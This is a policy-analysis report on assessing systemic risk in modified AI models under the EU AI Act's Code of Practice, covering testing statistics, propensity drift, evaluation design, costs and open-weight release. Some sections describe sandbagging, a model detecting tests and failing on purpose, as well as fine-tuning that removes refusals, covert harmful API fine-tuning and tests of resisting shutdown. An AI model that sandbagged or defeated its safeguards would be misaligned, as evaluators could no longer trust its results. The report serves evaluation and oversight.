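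With 200 questions per model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores is about ±10 percentage points. A test that small could easily miss an increase from 40% to 48%. Many benchmarks for dangerous skills are small because experts have to write the questions, so providers will often be unable to rule out a small increase in those skills.

Using several benchmarks makes it even harder to show that two versions match. The Code requires a similarly safe model to match its reference model on all the relevant benchmarks. If an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten benchmarks, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about 11%. Raising that to 80% would require about 7,100 questions per benchmark. A provider that can't get that many is strongly tempted to choose a wider margin.

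The right margin depends on how much a higher score adds to the risk of harm, which in turn depends on the model's other capabilities, so statistics can't determine it. The provider should choose the margin before it sees the results, because afterwards it can always find one that the model meets.

Rare failures need a different calculation. If a model refuses all of 100 harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 requests without a failure.

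### Asking both versions the same questions

The figure of 3,300 applies if the two versions' answers are independent of each other, as when each gets its own random set of questions. Usually both versions answer the same questions. Most questions that were hard for the original are still hard for the modified version, so much of the random variation cancels out in the difference between their scores.

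Kübler and colleagues use the term "flip" for a question that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two versions are equally accurate overall, the variance of the difference between their scores is the flip rate (the share of questions that flip) divided by the number of questions. In their example, with accuracy around 50% and a flip rate of 10%, this is about a fifth of the variance for independent samples.

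With the same 3-point margin as before, the number of questions needed falls sharply if the versions give similar answers.

| Flip rate | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 340 |
| 10% | 690 |
| 20% | 1,370 |
| 30% | 2,060 |
| Independent samples, for comparison | 3,300 |

Using the same questions therefore helps most when the modification is small. A provider doesn't know the flip rate in advance, so it could run a small trial first to decide how many questions to use.

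Suppose two versions of a model answer the same 1,000 questions on a dangerous subject. On 42 questions only the original is right, and on 58 only the modified version is right. The flip rate is therefore 10%, and the modified version scores 1.6 points higher. An ordinary test would not find this increase statistically significant at the 5% level. But the upper limit of the increase is about 3.2 points, so the provider can't claim that it is within a 3-point margin either, and needs to test more questions.

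Some answers flip even when the model hasn't changed. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B twice in exactly the same way and found that 1.3% of its answers flipped. Up to 2.8% flipped when they used different hardware or software, which in theory should have made no difference. Tiny rounding errors accumulate as the model runs and occasionally change an answer. A provider that finds a flip rate of 2% after an update may therefore be seeing only this noise.

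They also suggest shortening tests by dropping questions whose results never change. When they ran the model ten times with slightly random answers, the results stayed the same for 5,604 of the 12,032 questions in one benchmark. Dropping these questions is sensible for their purpose of checking whether a faster version of a model has lost accuracy. It could be a serious mistake in a risk assessment, because a modified model would reveal a new dangerous ability by correctly answering questions that the original always fails.

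Someone who uses several benchmarks also has to decide how to combine them. Pooling all the answers works best if the change affects every benchmark a little, while testing the most affected benchmark works best if the change is concentrated in one. The L1 and L∞ distances involve the same trade-off. For systemic risks, a concentrated change is usually the greater concern, so a provider shouldn't rely on pooled results alone.

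### Measuring tendencies

The methods so far mainly measure what a model can do. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognised that a model's propensities, and so its risk, could change while its capabilities stayed the same, but they left this for future work. Three of those four researchers have since helped to develop a method for measuring propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first formal framework for doing so in AI.

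More ability generally helps with a task, but too much or too little of a tendency can cause failure. Suppose a model prefers red and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot has $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot has $200, only a strong preference does. Researchers can estimate the strength of the model's preference from which questions it gets wrong.

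Each question therefore gets a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, between which a model with tendency *t* will probably succeed. Apart from a scaling factor, the probability of success is:

σ(*a*(*t* − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − *t*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *a* sets how sharply success falls off at the limits. The researchers choose the value of *t* that best fits the model's answers. Estimating *t* before and after a modification would show how far the tendency had moved.

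They tested this by instructing models to behave in more or less biased ways. In most cases, the measured tendency closely followed the instructions. They then used models' abilities and tendencies to predict success on six ordinary benchmarks. Adding tendencies slightly improved predictions for benchmarks outside the predictor's training data, but made no significant difference for those in it.

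The four tendencies they chose were a preference for red or blue, aversion to risk, extraversion, and readiness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. The last might contribute to some harms, but none is a willingness to help with an attack or a resistance to being switched off. The researchers also changed the tendencies through instructions, so it is less certain that the method would work as well for changes caused by training.

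*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests tendencies closer to the Code's risks. Its questions cover whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs, whether it accepts being stopped or altered, and whether it refuses harmful requests. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, to see how large a change had to be for the questions to detect it. He also measured noise by comparing repeated runs of the same model, which should show no difference.

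The method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Training on harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but an overall score would have missed this because only some tendencies changed. Summed scores can therefore hide changes in propensities as well as in capabilities.

One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful, and the change appeared only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, it became steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Operators often reduce or disable reasoning to save money, so a provider that tests only the default setting could miss a change that its customers will encounter. Kaplan tested only two small models, but running the same questions with reasoning on and off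 costs little.

He asked each question in six different wordings, which provides less information than asking six separate questions. For two of the three tendencies, his 180 prompts came from only 30 questions. If the correlation between answers to the same question were 0.5, the 180 prompts would give only about as much information as 51 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for the margin of error when questions are grouped this way.

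An AI judge rated the answers. Kaplan argues that the judge's biases mostly cancel out, because they affect the ratings before and after the modification in the same way. But they may not cancel out if the modification makes the model more like the judge. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to models that make similar mistakes to their own, even after taking accuracy into account. A modifier that trains on one model's output should therefore use a different model as the judge, preferably from an unrelated family.

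### Distance is not risk

None of these distances measures risk directly, since a model can change a great deal in harmless ways. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another of the six studies, points out that a highly capable model isn't necessarily high-risk and that a less capable one can still be dangerous. It recommends combining capability tests with safety benchmarks, which test for specific harmful outputs and behaviours.

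Profiles, like benchmark scores, are less informative once a model answers nearly everything correctly. Testers can find the difficulty level at which a model succeeds half the time only if some questions are hard enough that it fails them more than half the time. Without such questions, a provider could report a distance of zero between two versions that differ considerably, so it should check that the original still fails a fair share of the hardest questions.

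Safety benchmarks are less mature than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren mentions a survey of 144 safety benchmarks, but many cover very specific issues, and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Among the compulsory risks, tests for cyber offence are fairly well developed, while tests for harmful manipulation are at an early stage, partly because manipulation can develop over a long conversation that a single question cannot reproduce.

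## What evidence makes a modifier's assessment sound?

The reliability of a modified model's test results depends on the quality of the tests. Appendix 3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets the standard for tests in a full assessment. A modifier that signs the Code after becoming a provider must meet the same standard as a large developer.

Suppose a biotechnology firm downloads an open-weight systemic-risk model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 8 × 10^24 FLOP, 40% of the original figure, to train it further on biology papers, laboratory protocols and genetic sequences. The firm plans to keep the new weights on its own servers and sell access to drug companies and universities, with tools for searching the literature and designing experiments. Because 40% is above the one-third criterion, the firm should expect to be the provider of a new systemic-risk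 model. It has the original weights and the public model card but not the original Model Report, so it probably can't use the original as a safe reference model and needs to do a full assessment.

### What rigorous testing involves

The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, which means the results are accurate for the test itself. Its glossary suggests using large enough samples, repeating tests under varied conditions, reading the model's outputs in detail and keeping test questions out of the training data. Keeping them out is difficult for the biotechnology firm because its training data may include published biology tests or papers that discuss the answers. Some test authors add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove copies of the test, but a paper that quotes a few questions may leave it out.

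Leaked questions inflate a model's score, so they are more likely to cause a false alarm than false reassurance. But if the original model had memorised the same questions, both versions would score highly and the comparison would not show what the firm's training had added. The firm employs biologists, who can write new questions after the training data are final.

Evaluations also need external validity, meaning that their results reflect how the model behaves outside the test. A model that picks the right answer in a multiple-choice virology test may still be little help to someone whose experiment has failed. A human uplift study tests this more directly by giving one group the model and another only ordinary resources, then comparing how well they do. These studies take time. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* lists one on novices in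 biology that came out in February 2026 but covered models from mid-2025.

The Code's third requirement is reproducibility, meaning another team could get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions. The firm controls the weights, so it can save the exact version it tested, along with the system prompt, tools, token budgets and scoring code. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers a checklist for all three requirements, organised by stage from design to documentation, with separate suggestions for benchmarks and uplift studies.

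### Which versions to test

A single set of scores for the finished product would not be enough. The firm needs at least five sets of results.

| What the firm tests | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| The modified model with its planned tools and a large token budget, but no refusals or filters | The most help an attacker could get |
| The original model under identical conditions | How much of that help the new training added |
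| The finished product as customers will use it | Whether refusals and filters work in normal use |
| The finished product under deliberate attack | How much effort it takes to get round the safeguards |
| The modified model on subjects far from biology | Side effects of the training, such as emergent misalignment |

Under the Code, providers must consider how companies already use similar models, as well as their own planned products. If a provider knows that a competitor has connected a similar model to laboratory robots, it has to test for that use too, unless it can rule out similar uses of its own model.

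To measure the most help an attacker could get, the firm can train a copy of its model to comply with every request. Otherwise, each refusal would count as a failed task and make the model look less capable than it is. The Code expects testing teams to have enough engineering support to find refusals and software bugs that lower scores.

The number of attempts a model gets also affects its score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, compares what eight developers reported about elicitation. OpenAI gave GPT-5 12 attempts at some hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts at its cyber tests. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts is 1 − 0.9^12, or about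 72%. A modifier that ran its model once per task and compared the result with a published 12-attempt score could wrongly conclude that its training had made the model much worse. It can avoid this by running both the original and the modified model itself.

The other five developers, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, reported nothing about elicitation for the models in the comparison. The European Commission's page lists only xAI among them as having signed the Safety and Security chapter. Three of the five models, Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6, have open weights, so a modifier is likely to start from models like these. The modifier would then have to work out for itself how to draw out their full abilities.

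Tests of safeguards should be as thorough as the final decision requires. If the firm plans to rely on a filter that blocks dangerous questions about viruses, skilled testers should spend days trying to get past it. If customers can fine-tune the model, the testers should also try to remove its refusals by fine-tuning. The filter will probably cause commercial problems, because vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions as attackers. If the firm loosens the filter after customers complain, the earlier test results no longer apply.

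### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Providers have to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk.

Suppose the biotechnology firm's model can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, but it recognises 60% of them as tests and fails those on purpose. Its measured score would be 0.4 × 50%, or 20%. If the firm had set its limit at 40%, the model would pass.

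The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, examined whether an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being evaluated. The UK institute checked its findings by varying key features of the test environment. The modifier could run a similar check by giving its model the same task twice, once in an obviously artificial setting and once with realistic files, names and interruptions. A large gap between the scores would suggest that the setting affects the model's behaviour.

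The firm should also be suspicious if, after so much training on biology, the model scores lower than the original on dangerous biology. Refusals or a bug might explain the lower score, but so might sandbagging. A model that fails easy questions but answers harder ones on the same subject also deserves a closer look.

The firm could then train a copy of the model on correct answers to a few dozen unrelated questions. If the copy's score on the dangerous tasks jumped, the model probably already had the ability, since so few examples could hardly have taught it. If the score stayed the same, the firm would learn less, because the training might have failed to change the model's behaviour.

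Test conditions can also hide a change without deliberate deception. Kaplan's small model looked normal until he switched off its reasoning, so the firm should test with reasoning on and off if customers will be able to choose the setting.

Data from real use may help, because ordinary requests give a model fewer clues that someone is testing it. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office raised such data with the Code's signatories in July 2026, as a complement to testing before release. The firm could first release the model to a small group of customers and check whether it behaves as it did in the tests. But this evidence arrives only after release, and a few months of normal use would provide little evidence about rare attacks.

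### The evidence for each of the four risks

The firm changed only the model's knowledge of biology, but it has to decide whether all four compulsory risks are acceptable.

| Risk | Evidence the firm can produce | What it probably can't provide | Result that should stop release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Tests of planning and troubleshooting on both versions; attacks on the safeguards | Results on classified material; trials with dangerous pathogens | The model gets novices past steps that used to stop them, and testers can repeatedly get round the safeguards |
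| Loss of control | Long tasks with little supervision; tests of whether the model accepts correction and shutdown | Proof that the model has no hidden triggers | The model disables monitoring or tries to copy itself in a realistic test, and the firm can't fix the cause |
| Cyber offence | Published hacking exercises, run on both versions | A months-long trial by professional attackers | The model reaches a risk tier for which the firm lacks adequate safeguards |
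| Harmful manipulation | Long simulated conversations; small studies with volunteers | Effects on a whole population | The model is much better than the original at spreading false health claims, and the firm can't prevent that use |

The firm's own biologists can help assess the first risk by writing realistic tasks and judging the answers. They will have more trouble putting the results in context. GovAI finds that biological evaluations are difficult to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The firm therefore can't use a published score for another company's model to judge whether its own is unusually dangerous, which makes the comparison with the original model more important. The firm also needs to test the model on chemistry, where training on toxins might help an attacker, and at least check that the model's knowledge of nuclear and radiological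 weapons hasn't changed.

Training on biology is unlikely to make the model much better at hacking. The firm can check this without writing its own tests by using Meta's CyberSecEval, an openly available set that Vanschoren points to. But if the original and modified models perform alike, the firm still has to find out how dangerous the original was, because it has no access to the original provider's reasoning.

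It also has to allow for attackers with more time than its testers. The Code's rules on protecting weights from theft describe an outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Over three months, that is about 600 working days, compared with 60 for a team of three testers working for 20 business days.

Evidence on loss of control is weaker. Vanschoren says evaluation in this area is at an early stage and cites METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete on its own. Because this measures ability, the firm would have to test separately whether its model had become more inclined to resist correction.

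The tests for manipulation also have limits. Vanschoren's examples include OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one AI model tries to persuade another to send it money. The test is easy to repeat, but a model that succeeds at it may not be able to persuade people. A study with volunteers would be more convincing. The firm has a particular reason to run one, because a model that sounds like an expert in biology may be more persuasive about vaccines or epidemics even when it is wrong.

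### Who runs the tests?

The Code requires a testing team to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. It lists a PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work as signs of a suitable background. The biotechnology firm's scientists could qualify to assess biological risks, but they would need to work with people who know how to draw out a model's abilities. The firm probably employs no specialists in cyber-attacks or manipulation, so it would have to hire them.

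Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. They need significant expertise, secure systems and an agreement to protect confidential information, and they can't depend on the firm financially or operationally. The Code has two exceptions. One covers similarly safe or safer models and probably won't help the firm. The other applies if the firm searches early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and still can't find anyone qualified. The firm must then justify the lack of outside testing in its Model Report and account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

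A 20-day public call followed by 20 business days for the evaluators' work would take about eight weeks, so the firm should start looking for evaluators while the model is still training.

Large developers do not always allow that much time. The Future of Life Institute reports that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5 before release was two to three weeks. That may be enough for a team that already has its tests ready.

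Evaluators also received different kinds of access. OpenAI gave some of them a version of GPT-5 without refusals or filters, while Google DeepMind's evaluators could use Gemini 2.5 Pro with the filters off but had no deeper access. The biotechnology firm could give evaluators more access than either company did, because the original weights are already public. It could let them examine the internal activity of both the original and modified models, as long as they kept the modified weights secure.

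The AI Office is still working out what good outside evaluation requires. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a report on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to another workshop, on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models. A provider that finds no evaluators should expect questions from the AI Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office's first formal requests for information, sent on 29 August 2026, covered outside evaluation among other subjects.

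### Can a small firm afford this?

Vanschoren calls the cost of extensive benchmarking a significant barrier but gives no figures. As a rough estimate, if the biotechnology firm had three people spend 20 business days on each of the four risks, the work would take 240 person-days, or €240,000 at an assumed €1,000 a day. Computing costs would be extra. If the firm ran the 71 hacking exercises from McFadyen and colleagues on both versions of the model, with ten attempts per exercise on each version and 50 million tokens per attempt, it would use 71 billion tokens, or €71,000 at an assumed €1 per million.

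Training would cost far more than the tests. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs €2 an hour, 8 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or €11 million. The tests would add about 3%. That estimate excludes outside evaluators, an uplift study and the work of writing a safety framework, but even if the real cost were three times as high, it would be less than a tenth of the training budget.

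At the same prices, any modifier that uses more than one-third of a systemic-risk model's training compute has spent at least €4.6 million on computing. Such a company may have few employees, but it can probably pay for basic tests. Testing is a heavier burden for later updates, since a €500,000 training run might require many of the same tests.

The Code gives small and medium-sized enterprises, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", some relief:

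- They may put less detail in their Model Reports, to the extent that their size makes this necessary.
- They can assign oversight of systemic risk to one board member instead of a committee.
- They can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation, both before and after release.

The tests still have to meet the same standard. The Code says only that the AI Office "may provide support or resources", so a small firm can't count on getting money or finding an available evaluator.

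Sharing tools and test results would reduce costs further. Vanschoren recommends shared testing infrastructure and open-source safety benchmarks. Some tools already exist, such as Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free evaluation software, which also works with models on a company's own machines. Modifiers that start from the same original model could also share its test results. If five firms split the cost of testing the original equally, and that testing would otherwise make up half of each firm's bill, each firm would save 40%.

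Lack of expertise is a harder problem than lack of money, especially for weapons-related risks. The biotechnology firm can credibly show whether its training made the model better at biology tasks that resemble dangerous ones, and whether its filters withstand people of ordinary skill, but not that the model would be useless to a trained weapons scientist. It lacks the classified knowledge needed to judge the model's answers and has no experience of how weapons programmes succeed or fail. Substitute tests wouldn't fully solve this, because someone with access to the classified material has to confirm that they are realistic.

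A small modifier should therefore leave the most sensitive tests to a government institute or specialist evaluator. If none will take the work, the firm could limit its claim to what it has tested and restrict access accordingly. Publishing the weights of a biology model without specialist review would be hard to justify, since the firm could not take them back if its assessment proved wrong.

### From results to a decision

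The biotechnology firm needs more than test scores to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It first needs a scenario, such as one in which a person with some scientific training but no experience with dangerous viruses tries to cause an outbreak. It then estimates how much its model would raise that person's chance of success.

The example below uses invented numbers and the assumption that attackers stopped by the safeguards will use the original model instead, since it is already public. If the safeguards stop a share *b* of attackers and the others succeed with probability *q*, the average chance of success per attempt is *b* × 0.1% + (1 − *b*) × *q*.

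| Situation | Share of attackers stopped | Chance of success for the others | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model only | – | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Modified model without safeguards | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Modified model, best estimate | 90% | 1% | 0.19% |
| Modified model, with a safety margin | 70% | 3% | 0.97% |
| With a safety margin and vetted customers only | 95% | 3% | 0.245% |

Suppose the firm's limit is 0.3%. The model passes on the firm's best estimate, but the safety margin that the Code requires must also allow for weak elicitation. If the tests missed some of the model's ability and the filters prove weaker than expected, the chance of success is about five times the best estimate and well above the limit. The firm could bring it back below the limit by selling only to institutions whose identity and purpose it has checked, provided the checks keep out 95% of attackers.

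Besides the probability, the firm needs risk tiers based on capabilities. It might define a tier as the point at which novices with the unprotected model complete twice as many harmless stand-in laboratory tasks as novices with only a search engine. GovAI recommends specifying how the company will respond at each threshold, which would make it harder for the company to lower its standards after seeing the results.

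Vetted customers may need weaker filters for legitimate research, and GovAI finds that evaluations address such trusted-access arrangements less consistently than ordinary releases. A firm that sells only to these customers should test the version they will use and consider what happens if someone steals a customer's account.

The firm must judge the total risk from its own model, not just the risk it adds to the public original, though comparing the two models provides useful evidence. Some developers' frameworks contain "marginal risk" clauses, which let them accept a risk partly because other models already pose it. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office would allow such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. Counting only the added risk wouldn't help the firm in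 this example anyway, because once it includes its safety margin, its model raises the chance of success almost tenfold unless the firm restricts access.

If the risk is still too high, the firm must not release the model. It could add safeguards and assess the risks again, or remove the most dangerous data and repeat the training. Repeating the training could cost another €11 million, so it makes sense to run lighter evaluations a tenth and a quarter of the way through, when changing the data still costs little.

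If the firm does release the model, it has to state in its Model Report when its reasoning would no longer hold. Its conditions could include:

- someone steals or publishes the modified weights;
- testers find a way round the filters that works in more than 5% of attempts;
- a customer connects the model to automated laboratory equipment;
- a new uplift study finds that similar models help novices more than the firm assumed;
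- monitoring shows that vetted customers are sharing their access.

The 5% figure is another invented example. The Code's requirements may also change. GovAI says some of its recommendations depend on new guidance or a revised Code, and the European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

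## Who answers for changes too small to make the modifier a provider?

Most modifications use far less than a third of the original model's training compute, so the company that makes one usually doesn't become a provider and doesn't have to assess systemic risks. This applies to the security company in the earlier example, whose training on exploit code used less than 2% of even the lower, substitute threshold but may have made the model much better at finding software flaws. If the AI Act requires anyone to assess that risk, it is the original provider, which may not know that the company exists.

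The larger the original model, the more it can be changed without an assessment. At the computing prices in the biotechnology example, a company that modified a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and knew that figure, could spend almost €230 million without meeting the criterion. The European Commission could still decide that such a change was significant, but only if it knew about the change.

If the original model is below the systemic-risk threshold, its provider never had to assess systemic risks either. In most such cases, nobody has to assess them before or after a small modification.

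### Does the original provider have to foresee small changes?

The Commission holds whoever makes a large modification responsible because, in its view, the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such modifications will change the systemic risk. This seems to imply that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The Commission doesn't say so, but if those effects were just as unforeseeable, the same argument would apply to whoever makes small modifications.

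The Code supports this reading because it treats a model's vulnerability to having its guardrails removed as a source of systemic risk and requires a safety margin to account for people switching off safeguards.

A small change is not necessarily predictable, which weakens the inference. Betley and colleagues produced broad misalignment with 6,000 training examples, and nobody had foreseen it. Williams and colleagues think original developers probably cannot predict or address the risks of every possible modification.

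A provider can estimate the most harm that someone with a given budget and skill level could do with the model, even though it can't list every dataset that modifiers might use. This works better for deliberate misuse than for accidents, which have no obvious worst case. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubted that anyone could predict a change in behaviour from the size of a modification without testing it first.

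Measure 5.1 of the Code also requires providers to make safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and to take their release strategy into account. Samwald and colleagues give fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure. Once a provider publishes the weights, it has to rely mainly on trained refusals, which won't last long against someone who wants to remove them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo existing tamper-resistance techniques.

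The provider of an open model should therefore assume that some users will remove its refusals. It can then justify the release by showing that the model isn't dangerous even after users remove its refusals and train it further, or by trying to make the dangerous knowledge hard to restore.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI took the first approach before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

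Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how OpenAI did this with the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They played the part of a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they trained copies of the model to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They compared these copies with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

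| Test | Result for the worst-case version |
|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Almost none left, with general ability intact |
| Biology, four tests run by OpenAI | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the others |
| Biology, four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3–5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
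| Professional-level hacking challenges | A slight gain, within the margin of error, and still below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No success without hints, and none for o3 either |

The model improved more in biology than in hacking. Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser, neither of which helped with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks and mostly failed them for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching published code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

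A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the threshold in biology or hacking. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests.

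This is the most direct evidence a provider can produce about changes others might make, but it has limits. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills, that their scaffolds were simple, and that further pre-training might have added more knowledge. They also tested deliberate misuse, so the results provide little evidence about a well-meaning modifier whose training accidentally makes the model misaligned.

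Reaching the one-third criterion for the smallest systemic-risk models costs roughly a few million dollars. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a test that gives the attacker that budget would cover only a small part of the range of modifications that do not make the modifier a provider.

Unlike the comparison with the "High" threshold, the comparison with other open models shows how much the release adds to what people can already download. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other models, so they probably overstated the difference. But they warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single large step. Comparing each update with the last fully assessed version can't prevent this gradual increase, because each step may come from a different company.

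### Can a provider leave the dangerous knowledge out?

O'Brien and colleagues tested the second approach, removing hazardous text before training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents, and filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

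The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics but did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They still resisted after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best earlier methods did.

Filtering also remained effective after harmless training, which is more relevant to ordinary modifiers. After fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text, a filtered model showed no more knowledge of biological threats than before. The same training quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics. A customer who fine-tunes a filtered model for an unrelated purpose is therefore unlikely to bring the knowledge back by accident.

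A filtered model can still use hazardous information it is given, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking made this harder, but no defence in the study withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find such documents could also read them without the model's help. This is somewhat reassuring for a small model, but less so for one that can explain and combine what it reads.

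The models were also very small by current standards. The Commission's formula puts their training compute at 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (550 × 10^9), or about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a four-hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains. The tests measured factual knowledge with harmless stand-in questions, so they don't directly show how much a model would help with an attack.

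The attack also used only 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in training, while the one-third criterion would allow about 180 billion. An attacker would struggle to find that much hazardous text, but a company like the biotechnology firm could train on billions of tokens of legitimate research, including the papers on pathogens that the filter had removed. Filtering therefore seems to be a good defence against small-scale tampering and accidents, but it is unproven against a modifier with a large budget and a good reason to want the missing knowledge.

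A weak data filter may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. With refusals removed, the two performed about equally well in biology. The models may differ in other ways, but the result suggests a model can learn a subject well from half the usual material.

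Filtering is also harder to apply to cyber-attacks. A provider can remove papers about dangerous viruses without harming most customers, but finding software flaws draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

### After the weights are public

A provider that finds a serious problem in a model on its own servers can switch the model off. If it has published the weights, it can stop offering the download and ask hosting sites to remove their copies, but the copies on other people's machines will keep working, and so will the modified versions made from them. The Code's instruction to withdraw or recall a model whose risks are unacceptable therefore has much less effect on an open model.

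This is a reason to require a wider safety margin before publishing weights than before opening an API. The Code also suggests staging access, for instance by holding back the weights at first. A provider could offer the model through its own servers for several months, watch how customers fine-tune and misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

The provider must still monitor the model after releasing its weights. The Code's examples include watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media, and collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions. Providers must also tell modifiers and other outside parties about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents.

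The number of modified versions makes thorough monitoring impossible. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. A provider could test the few dozen most popular versions of its own model, which would probably account for much of the public use. It could then use what it learned about how quickly people remove the refusals and what skills they add to correct its assessment and design its next release. But it would learn almost nothing about modifiers who keep their weights private, including most serious attackers.

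An incident involving a modified version can also create duties for the original provider. Under the Code, serious incidents and near misses involving a "similar model", which must have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances, are possible grounds for a new assessment. A heavily altered version might not qualify, although an incident involving it could still show that the original assessment was wrong.

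The provider must report a serious incident to the AI Office if its model was involved "directly or indirectly", which arguably covers a modified copy. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Each deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, so a provider that monitors poorly may never have to report.

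Fine-tuning through an API is easier to supervise, but the provider has to test the tuned model as well as check the customer's data. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions, and neither data inspection nor filters caught it.

### More duties for the original provider

Policymakers could respond to the gap by requiring more of original providers. Williams and colleagues, who wrote before the Guidelines came out, expect this to be necessary. Original providers usually have more money and expertise than modifiers, many already restrict or monitor fine-tuning, and a regulator would need to supervise only a few companies. But many of the possible duties depend on how the provider releases its model.

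| Duty | Fine-tuning through an API | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test plausible harmful modifications before release | Possible | Possible |
| Leave a safety margin for modifications | Possible | Possible, and more important |
| Check who the modifiers are | Possible | Only at the first download, since people can pass copies on |
| Limit the amount of fine-tuning | Possible | Only as a licence term |
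| Watch for risky modifications | Possible | Only among versions that people publish |
| Cut off access | Possible | Impossible for existing copies |

A provider that had to prevent every harmful modification could comply only by never publishing weights. That would hurt the researchers and small companies that rely on open models and give large developers more power over what others can build. Even with closed models, a provider that feared penalties might forbid useful modifications or store its customers' conversations for long periods to prove it was monitoring them.

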